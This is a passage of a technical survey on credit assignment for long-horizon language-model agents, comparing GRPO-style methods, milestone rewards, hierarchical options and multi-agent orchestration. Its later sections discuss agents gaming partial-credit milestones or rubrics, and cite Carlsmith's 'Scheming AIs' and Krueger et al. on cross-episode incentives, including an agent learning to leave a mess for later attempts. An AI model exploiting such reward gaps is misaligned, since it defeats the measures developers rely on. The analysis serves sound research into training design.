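In both papers, the learner works from recorded runs. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) instead let the agent collect its own data and found a similar near-equivalence between final and step rewards. If a single dataset could cover every policy reasonably well, their algorithm needs only about $H$ times as many episodes with final rewards as a comparable algorithm needs with step rewards.

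They also constructed an exception, a two-step task whose reward depends on $d$ hidden numbers. The learner needs about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes if it sees each step's reward, but exponentially many in $d$ if it sees only the sum. The sum hides structure that is easy to learn from the separate rewards. Length can't explain the difference, since the task has only two steps.

Another of their results shows a risk in learning step rewards from final grades first and training the agent on them afterward. An early mistake in the learned rewards can keep the agent away from the runs that would correct it, so the agent may never recover. Chen and colleagues avoid this by fitting the rewards and the value estimates together.

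The theory suggests that step rewards moderately reduce the training needed when different runs overlap a lot and the final score adds up partial results. The reduction can be exponential when a task requires every step to be right and the agent almost never succeeds, which is also when signal coverage is lowest.

### Five ways to credit one failed run

Most practical methods keep the final grade and try to spread it over the steps more sensibly. To compare them, suppose an agent in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulator, has to put a hot mug on the desk within four steps. It makes four attempts:

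- **Run A** takes the mug, goes to the microwave, heats the mug and puts it on the shelf. It fails, although its first three steps were right.
- **Run B** takes the same three steps, puts the mug on the desk and passes.
- **Run C** takes the mug but never goes to the microwave, and fails.
- **Run D** never finds the mug, and fails.

Under GRPO, every step of run A gets an advantage of −0.58 and every step of run B gets +1.73. Heating the mug still gets net positive credit over the whole group, because run B's positive advantage is larger than run A's negative one. The three correct steps avoid a net penalty only because run B happened to pass.

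In *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld with GRPO. Between 39% and 47% of its runs completed at least one subtask but failed overall. At the peak, more than 40% of actions got credit in one run and blame in another when taken in the same state. After these opposite updates cancelled, less than 20% of the signal was left. Some cancellation is normal, since an action that leads to success half of the time should get both credit and blame. But cancellation on this scale shows that GRPO needs many runs to separate the quality of a step from the outcome of the run.

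**Comparing actions at shared states.** GiGPO, from Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, looks for moments when runs of the same task were in exactly the same state. For each such state it compares the returns that followed, discounted so that an early step earns less than a late one:

$$A_t = A^{E} + \omega\,\frac{R_t - \mathrm{mean}(R \text{ at this state})}{\mathrm{std}(R \text{ at this state})}, \qquad R_t = \gamma^{T-t} R .$$

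Here $A^{E}$ is the ordinary GRPO advantage, $R$ is the final grade and $\omega$ is a weight. Runs A and B both reach the same state, standing at the microwave with a hot mug. From there, choosing the shelf gets −1 and choosing the desk gets +1, which is the distinction the agent needs to learn. One step earlier, both runs heated the mug, so that action gets −1 in one run and +1 in the other, and this term cancels out.

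The discount also helps within a passing run. In Feng and colleagues' example from WebShop, a simulated online shop, the agent opens the wrong product, goes back to the results page and opens the right one. Both clicks start from the same page, and the second has the higher return because it is closer to the reward.

**Judging actions in hindsight.** HCAPO, from Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, doesn't need states to recur. After the run, the trainer shows the model the successful outcome and calculates how probable each action looks given that knowledge. It divides this score by the run's average to get a ratio $\rho_t$, so that actions which look useful in hindsight have a ratio above 1. The value of a step is then

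$$Q_t = \rho_t\,\gamma^{T-t} R ,$$

and the trainer adds a normalized version of it to the GRPO advantage. For run A, $R$ is zero, so $Q_t$ is zero at every step, whatever the ratios are. The method can separate useful steps from wasted ones in run B but not right steps from wrong ones in run A.

**Rewarding milestones.** BEACON, the method that Wang, Yan and colleagues propose, requires a program that detects when the agent has completed a subtask, such as picking up the mug or heating it. These milestones divide the run into segments. If a segment ends in a milestone at step $t_k$, each step in it earns

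$$r_t = R_{\text{ms}}\,\gamma^{t_k - t},$$

where $R_{\text{ms}}$ is the reward for a milestone. Steps in an unfinished segment earn nothing. The trainer compares each step's reward with the average reward per step among runs that reached the same milestone, and adds the difference, times a weight, to the GRPO advantage. The slip with the shelf therefore doesn't affect the comparison for heating the mug.

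The method assumes that once the agent reaches a milestone, how it got there hardly matters. That is reasonable when the milestone is a hot mug, but less so in software, where two edits can pass the same intermediate test and leave very different amounts of work for later.

**Mixing the two kinds of credit.** GACA, from *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), uses the same two terms as GiGPO but changes their balance at every step:

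$$A_t = (1-\lambda_t)A^{E} + \lambda_t A^{S}_t, \qquad \lambda_t = \min\{0.5 + 0.25\,c_t,\ 1\}.$$

$A^{S}_t$ is the shared-state term, and $c_t$ is how surprising (improbable) the agent's output was at that step, relative to the average for the run. The idea is that a surprising output often marks a choice between different actions, where comparing alternatives is most useful. At an average step, the shared-state term gets a weight of 0.75, and at a step twice as surprising as the average, it gets all the weight.

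The table applies the five rules to run A, with a discount factor of 0.95 and with the adjustable weights and the milestone reward set to 1. The agent's last step is assumed to be twice as surprising as each of the others. For BEACON, the finished task counts as the last milestone, and run A's unfinished segment is compared with run B's finished one.

| Step of run A | GRPO | GiGPO | HCAPO | BEACON | GACA |
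|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the mug | −0.58 | −1.15 | −1.15 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Go to the microwave | −0.58 | −1.28 | −1.15 | −0.60 | −0.67 |
| Heat the mug | −0.58 | −1.58 | −1.15 | −0.55 | −0.87 |
| Put it on the shelf | −0.58 | −1.58 | −1.15 | −1.58 | −0.96 |

None of the methods gives the three right steps positive credit. BEACON comes closest to singling out the mistake, giving it almost three times as much negative credit as any other step. The right steps earn no positive credit under BEACON because it compares runs, and run B reached the same milestones just as quickly. With GiGPO and GACA, most of the correction comes from adding up runs A and B, not from run A alone.

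The methods differ more when run B fails too. All final rewards are then zero, and so are the advantages under GRPO, GiGPO, HCAPO and GACA (apart from any small penalty for invalid commands). These methods just redistribute the information in the final grade. Only BEACON still provides a training signal, because its milestones add information beyond that grade.

### Gains over uniform credit

All four methods beat GRPO in the published comparisons. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed by Qwen2.5 models of two sizes:

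| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.8 | 77.6 | 56.8 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO | 86.7 | 90.8 | 67.4 | 75.2 |
| HCAPO | 87.0 | 91.4 | 68.5 | 73.8 |
| BEACON | 91.4 | 94.5 | 75.6 | 79.7 |
| GACA | 96.9 | 98.2 | 81.0 | 83.6 |

The rows come from different papers, and the later papers reuse GRPO scores from Feng and colleagues' experiments, so the table is a poor guide to which method is best. It can also exaggerate the gain over GRPO. The GACA experiments on ALFWorld with the smaller model include a control agent that gets only uniform episode credit but otherwise trains in the same way. That agent completed 85.9% of tasks, 13 points more than the GRPO score in the table. More than half of GACA's apparent 24-point gain therefore comes from something other than its way of assigning credit, such as longer training or choosing the best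 checkpoint.

In the same experiment, using only the shared-state term gave 84.6%, no better than uniform credit. An equal mixture of the two gave 93.1%, and the adaptive mixture gave 96.9%. Shuffling the adaptive weights among the steps of each run lowered the score to 88.5%, which supports the idea that the weights need to go to the right steps. But the shuffled version also did worse than a fixed weight close to the same average (92.4%), and each result seems to rest on a single training run, so differences of about four points may be partly chance. The results support combining both kinds of credit more strongly than they support this way of choosing the weights.

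BEACON's gain was largest on long tasks, where the smaller model scored 53.5% with GRPO and 92.9% with BEACON. On short tasks, it went from 76.7% to 96.8%. Wang, Yan and colleagues call a task long if its best solution takes more than seven steps, but a typical software repair takes far more. At both model sizes, the GRPO scores for long tasks are identical to those Tan and colleagues list for a single kind of task, finding and placing two objects. The long group may therefore consist only of that kind. If so, the gain could reflect how well milestones suit those tasks as much as how long they are.

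Wang, Yan and colleagues calculated that the share of runs that contributed to learning rose from 23.7% to 82.0% with BEACON. They counted partly successful runs under GRPO as useless, but GRPO does use those runs when another run in the group passes.

In WebShop, agents trained with HCAPO settled at about 5.8 steps per run, compared with 7.8 for GRPO, because hindsight gave less credit to unnecessary steps in successful runs. Scoring the actions took about 8% of training time. Tan and colleagues caution that the method depends on the model's own reasoning, so the credit may be less accurate with small models.

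None of these experiments includes tasks with hundreds of steps. Wang, Yan and colleagues note that shared states become rarer as runs progress, though they are common in a household with a few rooms or a shop with a fixed results page. Two attempts at the DeepChem repair start from the same files, but after a few different edits the two may never be in the same state again. GiGPO and GACA would then have few matching states in the part of a long run where matches are most needed.

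### Progress that leads nowhere

The main objection to partial credit is that an agent can make progress by the trainer's measure without getting closer to a solution. Suppose there are two ways to fix a bug. A quick patch always passes two milestones, such as removing the error message and making the user's script run, but is correct only 10% of the time. A redesign passes neither milestone until the end but is correct 30% of the time. If the trainer adds one point per milestone to the final grade and the redesign gets no milestone points, the patch earns 2.1 on average and the redesign 0.3. The agent learns to prefer the worse approach, and more training strengthens that preference.

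Group comparisons can add another error. If the trainer gives one point for each of the three milestones in the mug task and adds them up, the four runs score 2, 3, 1 and 0. GRPO then gives every step in run A an advantage of +0.45, including the mistaken step that put the mug on the shelf. Run A's advantage is now positive instead of negative, but it is still the same for good and bad steps.

This may partly explain why the benefit of frequent rewards depends on the training algorithm. In *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025) trained agents on text adventure games, household tasks and software tasks. They compared PPO, which uses a critic, with GRPO and with RLOO, which compares each run with the average of the others. Rewards at individual turns made training faster than a final reward alone, but final performance and stability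 varied a lot between algorithms. They advise tuning reward density for the chosen algorithm, since a reward scheme that works with PPO may not work with GRPO.

Defenders of partial credit suggest choosing milestones that every solution must pass and that a program can check from the state of the environment. Wang, Yan and colleagues prefer such checks to a learned model that scores each step, because agents can learn to exploit a model's errors. They also keep the final grade in the update. Milestones like these work for the mug task, where the agent has to pick up the mug and heat it, but many software tasks have several good solutions that share hardly any intermediate states.

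Another approach, used by GiGPO, HCAPO and GACA, is to redistribute the final reward without adding new ones. Every step of a failed run then has a return of zero, so the agent gets no reward for reaching a dead end. But this also means these methods can't help with tasks the agent never passes.

Jia and colleagues offer a more general answer, which is to reward changes in the chance of success. Take any policy $\mu$, and let $A^{\mu}(s,a)$ be how much an action raises or lowers the expected final reward if $\mu$ makes all the later choices. For any other policy $\pi$,

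$$J(\pi) - J(\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t} A^{\mu}(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where $J$ is the expected final reward. Since $J(\mu)$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, the policy that collects the most step rewards is also the one that passes most often. In the bug example, suppose $\mu$ chooses each approach half of the time, so it succeeds 20% of the time. Choosing the patch then earns −0.1 and choosing the redesign earns +0.1, which is the right order.

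Jia and colleagues prove that rewarding an agent at each turn for its chance of success, rather than for the change in that chance, can lead to a bad policy. For example, an agent with an even chance of success would get 0.5 points per turn, so it could collect five points by waiting ten turns, while finishing the task at once might earn only one.

The trainer can estimate these changes by saving the environment partway through a run and letting $\mu$ finish the task several times from there, but this uses a lot of compute when a repair takes 80 turns. The guarantee also weakens in proportion to the length of the task, because small errors in the step rewards add up. If $\mu$ never succeeds from any state the agent reaches, every change is zero. Under the theorem, however, $\mu$ can be a different, stronger model, which could succeed from states where the agent would fail.

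### When each choice is better

A final grade alone works better when the agent passes often enough that most groups contain both passes and failures, when large groups of runs are practical to collect, and when good solutions differ too much to share milestones. CANOPY met the first two conditions, and its score fell slightly when Pu and colleagues gave credit for the share of tests passed. A final grade also requires the developer to get only one measurement right.

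If some episodes pass but training is slow or noisy, a developer can next try redistributing the final grade across the steps, which adds little overhead. Comparing actions taken at the same state suits websites, menus and small simulated worlds, where the agent keeps returning to the same places. Before building this, a developer can count how many steps in existing logs have a state that exactly matches one in another run, and how many of those matches come late in the task. If there are few matches, hindsight credit is an alternative, provided the model can judge its own actions well enough.

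Milestones are worth building when nearly every group of runs fails and the alternatives, more runs or shorter tasks, are too expensive. They should be necessary for every solution the developer wants to allow, easy for a program to check and hard to fake, and each should be rewarded only once. The trainer should credit each milestone's reward to the steps that led to it instead of adding up the rewards over the run. Once the agent starts passing, the developer can reduce the milestones' weight so that more of the reward comes from the final grade. A rising milestone score with a flat pass rate is a sign that the agent is collecting partial credit for work that doesn't help it pass.

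Estimating how much each step changes the chance of success suits tasks with many routes to a solution. The developer must be able to save and restore the environment without much time or compute, and must have a policy that sometimes succeeds from the middle of the task.

To compare any method fairly with the uniform baseline, a developer needs to use the same code, number of updates and rule for choosing the final checkpoint for both. In the GACA experiments, those details affected the results at least as much as the new credit rule did.

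## Using options and hierarchies to shorten the decision sequence

Crediting each of 200 steps is hard partly because there are so many. A developer can group the steps into longer units, such as "find the faulty function", and let the agent learn which unit to choose. Researchers have studied this idea, called hierarchical reinforcement learning, for decades.

### Options and the semi-Markov update

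Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, called such a unit an option. It has three parts:

- an initiation set, which contains the states where the agent can start the option
- a policy, which chooses the actions while the option runs
- a termination condition, which gives the probability of stopping in each state.

An option for opening a door, for example, is available only where there is a door. Its policy has the agent reach for the knob and turn it, and the option ends when the door is open. An ordinary action is an option that always lasts one step, so an agent can choose between single actions and longer options in the same way.

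Suppose the agent starts option $o$ in state $s$, and the option ends $k$ steps later in state $s'$. The trainer then updates its estimate of the option's value:

$$Q(s,o) \leftarrow Q(s,o) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma^k \max_{o'} Q(s',o') - Q(s,o)\right], \qquad r = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma^{i-1} r_i .$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $r$ is the discounted reward collected while the option ran. This is semi-Markov Q-learning, named after semi-Markov decision processes, in which actions take varying amounts of time. Ordinary Q-learning is the case $k=1$.

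The update connects the state $s$ where the option began directly to the state $s'$ where it ended. If $s'$ has a high value, the estimate for $s$ reflects it immediately, without the value first passing through the $k-1$ states in between. The factor $\gamma^k$ keeps the discounting the same as over $k$ single steps, so options help the estimate reach its correct value sooner but don't make a distant reward worth more.

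Sutton and colleagues showed this in a grid of four rooms joined by hallways, with hand-built options that led from anywhere in a room to one of its exits. When the goal was in a hallway, two rounds of planning with these options gave every state an accurate value, while two rounds with single moves left most states at their initial value of zero. In a separate learning experiment, agents with the options reached the goal much faster even in their first episode. But when the goal was in the middle of a room, agents restricted to the hallway options did worse in the long run than agents that could also use single moves.

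### Ten options of twenty steps

Consider an agent that learns a 200-step task by one-step Q-learning, with a reward only at the end and all estimates starting at zero. If every run follows the same successful path and the trainer updates after each step, the first run changes only the estimate for the last step, the second also changes the one before it, and so on. The estimate for the first step therefore doesn't change until about the 200th run. If the agent instead handles the task as ten options of 20 steps each, the estimate for the first option changes by about the tenth run.

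GRPO doesn't have this delay, but a hierarchy can still help it assign credit if the trainer credits the high-level choices separately. The trainer then compares ten choices of subtask instead of 200 individual actions. If the prompt only asks the agent to plan, the usual GRPO update still gives every token in the run the same advantage.

The low-level steps still have to succeed. If each step is right 98% of the time and one mistake is fatal, a 20-step option succeeds with probability $0.98^{20} \approx 0.668$. All ten succeed with probability

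$$0.668^{10} \approx 0.98^{200} \approx 0.018 .$$

Grouping the steps does not change the pass rate $p = q^H$. It rises only when the steps themselves improve, for example to 13% if the per-step success rate $q$ reaches 0.99.

A hierarchy can still make other improvements possible. If a program can grade one 20-step subtask separately, 96% of groups of eight attempts at it will contain both passes and failures, compared with 13% for the whole task. If the agent can recognize a failed option, undo it and retry once, its chance of finishing all ten subtasks rises to about 31%. If a reliable tool carries out the 20 steps, the agent no longer has to learn them, which is how macro actions helped in Kim and colleagues' Sudoku experiments. These gains come from the extra grade, the second attempt or the reliable tool, so a developer should check which of them a proposed hierarchy provides.

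### Where options come from

The simplest way to obtain options is for the developer to write them. For example, a tool that runs a test suite and returns only the failures replaces several commands with one. However, hand-written options are rigid. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria et al., 2025) gives the example of a robot with a fixed skill for opening doors, which fails when a door is stuck and needs an unusual push. A fixed set of options may exclude the best policy, which single actions can always represent, so it is safer to keep the ordinary commands available alongside the tools.

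A second approach uses a manager that sets subgoals and a worker that learns to reach them. It goes back to Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton's feudal reinforcement learning (1992). *SCOPE* (2025) describes the general form, in which a high-level policy selects subtasks and a low-level policy learns each one as a separate reinforcement learning problem. The worker can then learn from reaching a subgoal even when the whole task fails.

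Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016), in *The Option-Critic Architecture*, objected that such a worker optimizes its own reward and ignores the effect on the overall objective. Their method learns the options from the task reward alone, and the developer chooses only how many there should be. To decide when an option $\omega$ should stop, it compares the value of continuing with the value of choosing again:

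$$A_\Omega(s,\omega) = Q_\Omega(s,\omega) - V_\Omega(s).$$

If an option's advantage in a state is negative, the update makes the option more likely to stop there. Bacon and colleagues moved the goal in the four-rooms grid after 1,000 episodes, and their agent recovered faster than agents that learned with single actions only.

### Options that shrink or take over the task

Bacon and colleagues also found that their options tended to get shorter during training. If the agent picks the best option whenever it stops, $V_\Omega$ is the highest value available, so the update never favors continuing an option over choosing again. To counter this, Bacon and colleagues added a small constant to the advantage. *When Waiting is not an Option* (2017) developed the idea into a deliberation cost, a penalty for stopping. This produced longer options, but *The Termination Critic* (2019) found that options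 often still collapsed with this cost.

The opposite can also happen, with one option running from start to finish. *Diversity-Enriched Option-Critic* (2020) attributes this to the same update, which can suppress an option that looks worse before the agent has explored it properly. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) points out that both cases are equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning without options.

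Both extremes appear in an experiment by Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026), in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*. They trained agents in the four-rooms grid with different charges for stopping, and all of the agents reached the goal in every test:

| Charge for stopping | Average option length (steps) | Times an option ended | Steps to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 17.1 | 26.6 |
| Fixed | 2.3 | 11.5 | 30.2 |
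| Higher for short options | 27.3 | 1.6 | 68.7 |
| Based on the value of continuing | 3.0 | 6.7 | 19.1 |

The third agent made very few high-level choices but took by far the longest route, so using long options doesn't by itself indicate success. The last row is Ammoura and colleagues' own method, which penalizes the agent by the current option's value minus the best alternative's, or by zero if an alternative is at least as good. Even this agent's options lasted only three steps on average.

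It isn't clear that the length of the options explains option-critic's success. Liu and Jing (2026), in *When Do Options Help?*, forced every option to stop after one step, which removes any benefit from longer units. In one version of the grid, going from one option to eight still cut the expected route from 963 steps to 122. With learned stopping, the same change cut it from 962 to 117.

Their explanation is that the policy inside an option often settles on the first action that looks good in a state and never tries another. Extra options give the agent alternatives when one is stuck. The chance that all of them were stuck in the same state fell from 59% with one option to 4% with eight. In a version with a reward only at the goal, adding some random actions during training shortened the route for a single option from 307 steps to 55. With eight options and no added random actions, the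 route took 56 steps.

These results concern options learned in a small grid, and they don't contradict the benefit that Sutton and colleagues found from well-chosen, hand-built options. They suggest a useful control for any hierarchical agent, which is keeping its structure but making it choose a new subtask at every step, then measuring how much of the gain remains.

### Training a manager while its worker changes

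A manager can only judge a subtask by the current worker's attempts at it. If the best way to fix a bug starts with writing a test that reproduces it, but the worker can't yet write good tests, the manager learns to avoid that subtask. If the worker improves later, the manager may no longer choose the subtask often enough for its estimate to reflect the improvement. The worker has a similar problem, because the subtasks it practises change whenever the manager does.

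Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *HiMAC*, deal with this by training the two levels in turn. Their planner writes a list of subgoals before the first action, and the executor works through the list, producing a special marker when it considers a subgoal finished. Each round of training has two phases:

1. The planner writes several plans for the same task, and the executor carries out each one. The trainer compares the final returns within the group, as in GRPO, and updates only the tokens of the plans.
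2. The trainer takes the plan with the highest return and has the executor attempt it several times. It compares these runs with one another and updates only the tokens of the actions.

In the second phase, every run follows the same plan, so differences in the grade reflect how well the executor carried it out. Both phases base the grade on the result of the whole task, so the executor gets no extra reward for finishing a subgoal.

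With a 7-billion-parameter model, HiMAC completed 92.1% of tasks in ALFWorld, the household simulator, and 84.1% in WebShop, the simulated shop. When Jin and colleagues updated both levels at once, the scores fell to 85.3% and 74.8%. This supports training the two levels in turn. However, the planner and the executor are the same network, so neither stays fixed while the other is trained.

The evidence for the hierarchy itself is weaker. Jin and colleagues report that removing it lowered the scores to 77.6% and 66.1%, but these are exactly the GRPO scores Feng and colleagues published earlier. If Jin and colleagues reused them, the comparison also reflects any differences in code and prompts. Another team's GRPO run with the same model reached 85.4% on ALFWorld. Using that score as the baseline would cut the apparent gain on ALFWorld from 14.5 points to about seven.

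HiMAC also reached 75% on ALFWorld after about 110 rounds, compared with 150 for GRPO. But each HiMAC round collects one group of runs for the planner and another for the executor. If both groups have the eight runs listed in the paper's settings, HiMAC used more runs per task than GRPO to reach 75%. The WebShop episodes were limited to 15 steps, so these results provide little evidence about tasks with hundreds of steps.

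### Other two-level language agents

An earlier method, ArCHer (2024), used two levels, one for whole turns and one for the tokens within them. According to *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a critic learns the value of each complete response from stored runs, and the trainer uses that value as the reward for the tokens in the response. This separates credit for turns from credit for tokens. But each turn is still a high-level choice, so a 200-turn task still has 200 of them.

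*HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the original options. At each turn, the model decides whether to keep its current subgoal or switch to a new one, then chooses an action. The trainer treats the turns between two switches as one long step. It adds up their discounted rewards and discounts the next value by $\gamma^k$, as in the semi-Markov update. A critic with two outputs estimates the value of continuing with the current subgoal and the value of choosing a new one.

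HiPER completed 97.4% of ALFWorld tasks and 83.3% of WebShop tasks with the 7-billion-parameter model. Peng and colleagues also checked how much of the improvement came from the prompt alone, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld:

| Training method | Ordinary prompt (%) | Prompt with subgoals (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 68.2 | 81.3 |
| GRPO | 71.1 | 69.8 |
| GiGPO | 86.7 | 91.1 |
| HiPER | | 95.3 |

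Nearly half of HiPER's 27-point gain over ordinary PPO came from asking the model to state and keep a subgoal. The remaining 14 points came with hierarchical credit assignment. With the same prompt, HiPER led GiGPO, which compares actions taken at shared states, by only about four points. Each average comes from three training runs.

The subgoals did not collapse. The agent switched subgoals often early in training but later kept each one for several turns. This may be because HiPER compares the value of continuing with the average value of a new subgoal, not the value of the best one available, so continuing can score higher.

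### Main agents, sub-agents and who grades them

In many current systems, the worker is a separate agent with its own context. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a main agent that creates a sub-agent by giving it a subgoal, selected background information, a set of tools and a budget. The sub-agent works, often for dozens of steps, until it submits a result. From the main agent's side, each delegation is an option, since the result comes back many steps later.

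*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, finds that developers most often train only the main agent and leave the sub-agents frozen. This takes less compute and keeps the sub-agents from changing while the main agent learns, but it doesn't lower the sub-agents' own error rates. The main agent can only learn to give them clearer instructions or avoid assigning them tasks they can't do.

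*Multi-Agent Deep Research* (2025) instead uses M-GRPO, an extension of GRPO, to train the main agent and its sub-agents together. One run may call a sub-agent five times and another only once, so the number of sub-agent runs varies from batch to batch. M-GRPO makes these numbers match before training, then calculates separate group-relative advantages for the main agent and the sub-agents. According to the survey, applying GRPO to all the agents at once tends to fail, and normalizing the advantages separately for each agent fixes the problem.

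Someone also has to decide what counts as a good subtask. *MAS-Orchestra* (2026) mostly avoids this question by giving the main agent 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. This ties the reward to the real goal but has the usual drawbacks of a pass/fail grade. *Orchestra-o1* (2026) grades each of the main agent's decisions directly, using expert runs and a rubric with criteria such as whether the decision is valid and strategically useful. Every decision then gets feedback without repeated runs of the resource-intensive sub-agents. But the main agent learns to make decisions that fit the rubric, whether or not they lead to a correct answer.

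A local grade for the sub-agent carries a similar risk. Suppose the main agent in the DeepChem repair asks for a test that reproduces the bug, and the grader checks only that the test fails on the old code. A test that fails because it imports a missing file would pass this check, and the next sub-agent would waste its budget on the wrong error. BEACON's milestones have the same weakness.

Grading subtasks only by the final result has the opposite problem, because a subtask that produced a good test gets a low grade when a later sub-agent gets the fix wrong. As with milestones, a developer can keep the final grade in the training update and check whether runs with higher local scores also pass more often.

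The main agent's reward can also include a term that directly discourages length. *E³-Orch* (2026) rewards good results and well-formed plans, but subtracts the cost of carrying out the plans. Subtracting this cost has the same risks as an explicit length penalty.

### Why a hierarchy doesn't extend the reward

A hierarchy inside an episode doesn't help an agent learn from consequences that come after the episode. Sutton and colleagues specify that every option ends when its episode ends, so even the longest option can't pass back reward that arrives after grading. Having a sub-agent document the DeepChem fix doesn't change this, because a local grade for the documentation would reward text that the grader rates highly rather than the time it saves the next developer.

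A manager could coordinate the modernization of all of DeepChem's modules within one episode, with a single grade at the end. The reward would then account for problems that changes to the first module caused in the fourth, but only because the developer had moved the grade to the end of the whole project. A single agent without a hierarchy would have the same reward if it were graded at the same point.

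## Finding how far the reward reaches, and deciding whether it should reach further

The point at which an agent is graded doesn't always show which consequences the reward covers. *Two concepts of an "episode" (Section 2.2.1 of "Scheming AIs")* (Carlsmith, 2023) therefore separates two meanings of "episode". The intuitive episode is whatever unit seems natural to the developer, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user, with a reward at its end. The incentivized episode is the period after an action in which consequences can affect the training update, so that training can punish the agent for ignoring them.

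If training runs from January 1 to July 1, the incentivized episode can't be longer than six months, because no update can depend on anything that happens later. It is usually much shorter, and its length depends on the training process, regardless of what unit the developer calls an episode.

### One point today or ten tomorrow

Carlsmith gives the example of an agent that chooses each day between taking 1 point for itself (defecting) and giving 10 points to the next day's agent (cooperating). The developer calls each day an episode. Always cooperating earns 10 points a day from the second day on, while always defecting earns 1, but a plain policy-gradient method still learns to defect.

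The update formula shows why. Let $c_d$ be 1 if the agent cooperates on day $d$ and 0 if it defects. The reward on day $d$ is then

$$r_d = 10\,c_{d-1} + (1 - c_d).$$

The trainer multiplies this reward by the gradient for that day's action $a_d$. On average, this gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r_d \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_d)\right] = 10\,\mathbb{E}[c_{d-1}]\;\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_d)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[(1-c_d)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_d)\right].$$

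The first term is zero because the ten points reinforce whatever the agent does on the day they arrive, and since the probabilities of the two actions must add up to 1, these updates cancel out on average. Only the point for defecting contributes to the average update. If the policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and cooperates with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, the average update is $-p(1-p)$, which makes cooperation less likely. If the return covered two days instead of one, each act of cooperation would get credit for the ten points it produced, and the average update would be $+9p(1-p)$.

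Carlsmith wondered whether an unexpectedly good day might still reinforce the policy that led to it, at least early in training. The calculation suggests it would not, as long as the trainer uses only runs of the current policy. In a small batch, chance can push the policy either way, but there is no consistent pressure to cooperate.

### Short-sighted learners that cooperated

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested several training methods on a similar choice. Their agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action:

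| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round and lowers the next round's reward by a full point. The discount factor was zero, so the agent should have learned to defect. It almost always did when trained with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method.

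The result changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training. This method trains many agents side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. The rewards stayed the same, and each agent still learned from its current reward alone, but in large populations the agents often learned to cooperate. Cooperation was more common when the method compared and replaced agents more often.

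This happens partly because selection works over a longer time than the individual updates. When Krueger and colleagues replaced the selection step with a second REINFORCE learner that added up rewards over several rounds, cooperation appeared, but it disappeared when that learner counted only one round. Population-based training, however, produced cooperation even when selection happened after every round. An agent that is cooperating now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so it tends to start from a better position, and selection favors it even when based only on the current reward.

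Q-learning can make the same mistake without any population. Krueger and colleagues' version estimated the value of each action as its average reward so far. If each action were equally likely to follow cooperation or defection, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5. But if the agent repeats its previous action 90% of the time, defecting averages −0.4 and cooperating −0.1, so cooperation looks better even though it always lowers the current reward.

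In 30 runs, ten Q-learning agents cooperated most of the time. Five of those runs, taken alone, overstate how common the problem was, because the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of them. Agents cooperated most of the time only when Krueger and colleagues gave each one a single artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and started it in the better state. Without these conditions, every agent learned to defect. Where cooperation did appear, it persisted in runs of 50,000 steps.

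### What context swapping can fix

Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, moves each agent to a different copy of the environment after every step. An agent that cooperates then helps the next agent to arrive, which is its rival in the selection step. In the prisoner's dilemma, context swapping brought cooperation close to the level of plain REINFORCE, and no Q-learning agent cooperated most of the time. The main exception was a population of ten agents with selection after every round, where cooperation still reached 20%.

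Context swapping did little to reduce how much a simulated news service changed its users. In the simulation, recommending an article made users more interested in its topic, and users who disliked their recommendations visited less often. Population-based training predicted users' clicks more accurately, but it also changed the users faster. Krueger and colleagues think context swapping was unsuitable because the copies of the service became different from one another, so the best recommendations in one copy might be wrong in another.

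The method also assumes that the copies don't affect one another, which can hold for separate copies of a code repository but not for agents that all talk to the same customers. Swapping offers little protection if one policy controls every copy and the trainer adds up rewards across them, because it only changes which agent benefits from an earlier action.

### Tracing a later reward back to an earlier action

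A developer can look for the two conditions that a reward needs to reinforce an action from an earlier episode. The action must change something that lasts into the later episode, and some part of training must link the later reward to the action.

The search can start with whatever survives a reset. For a repair agent, this might include cached packages, saved notes, a shared test server or a branch that the cleanup script missed. Comparing the environment after a reset with a fresh copy will reveal many of these, but not changes in people, such as a maintainer who no longer reads the agent's patches carefully. The agent's text can also survive by entering the training data for a later version.

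If something does survive, the baseline is the next thing to check. Suppose eight attempts in a GRPO group run one after another on the same machine, and an attempt can take 1 point or give 10 to the next. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation, giving raises the group average by 1.25 and so lowers the giver's advantage by 1.25, while taking the point raises the taker's advantage by 0.875. The later reward affects the update for the earlier action, but it discourages cooperation, so an agent trained this way could learn to leave a mess for the next attempt.

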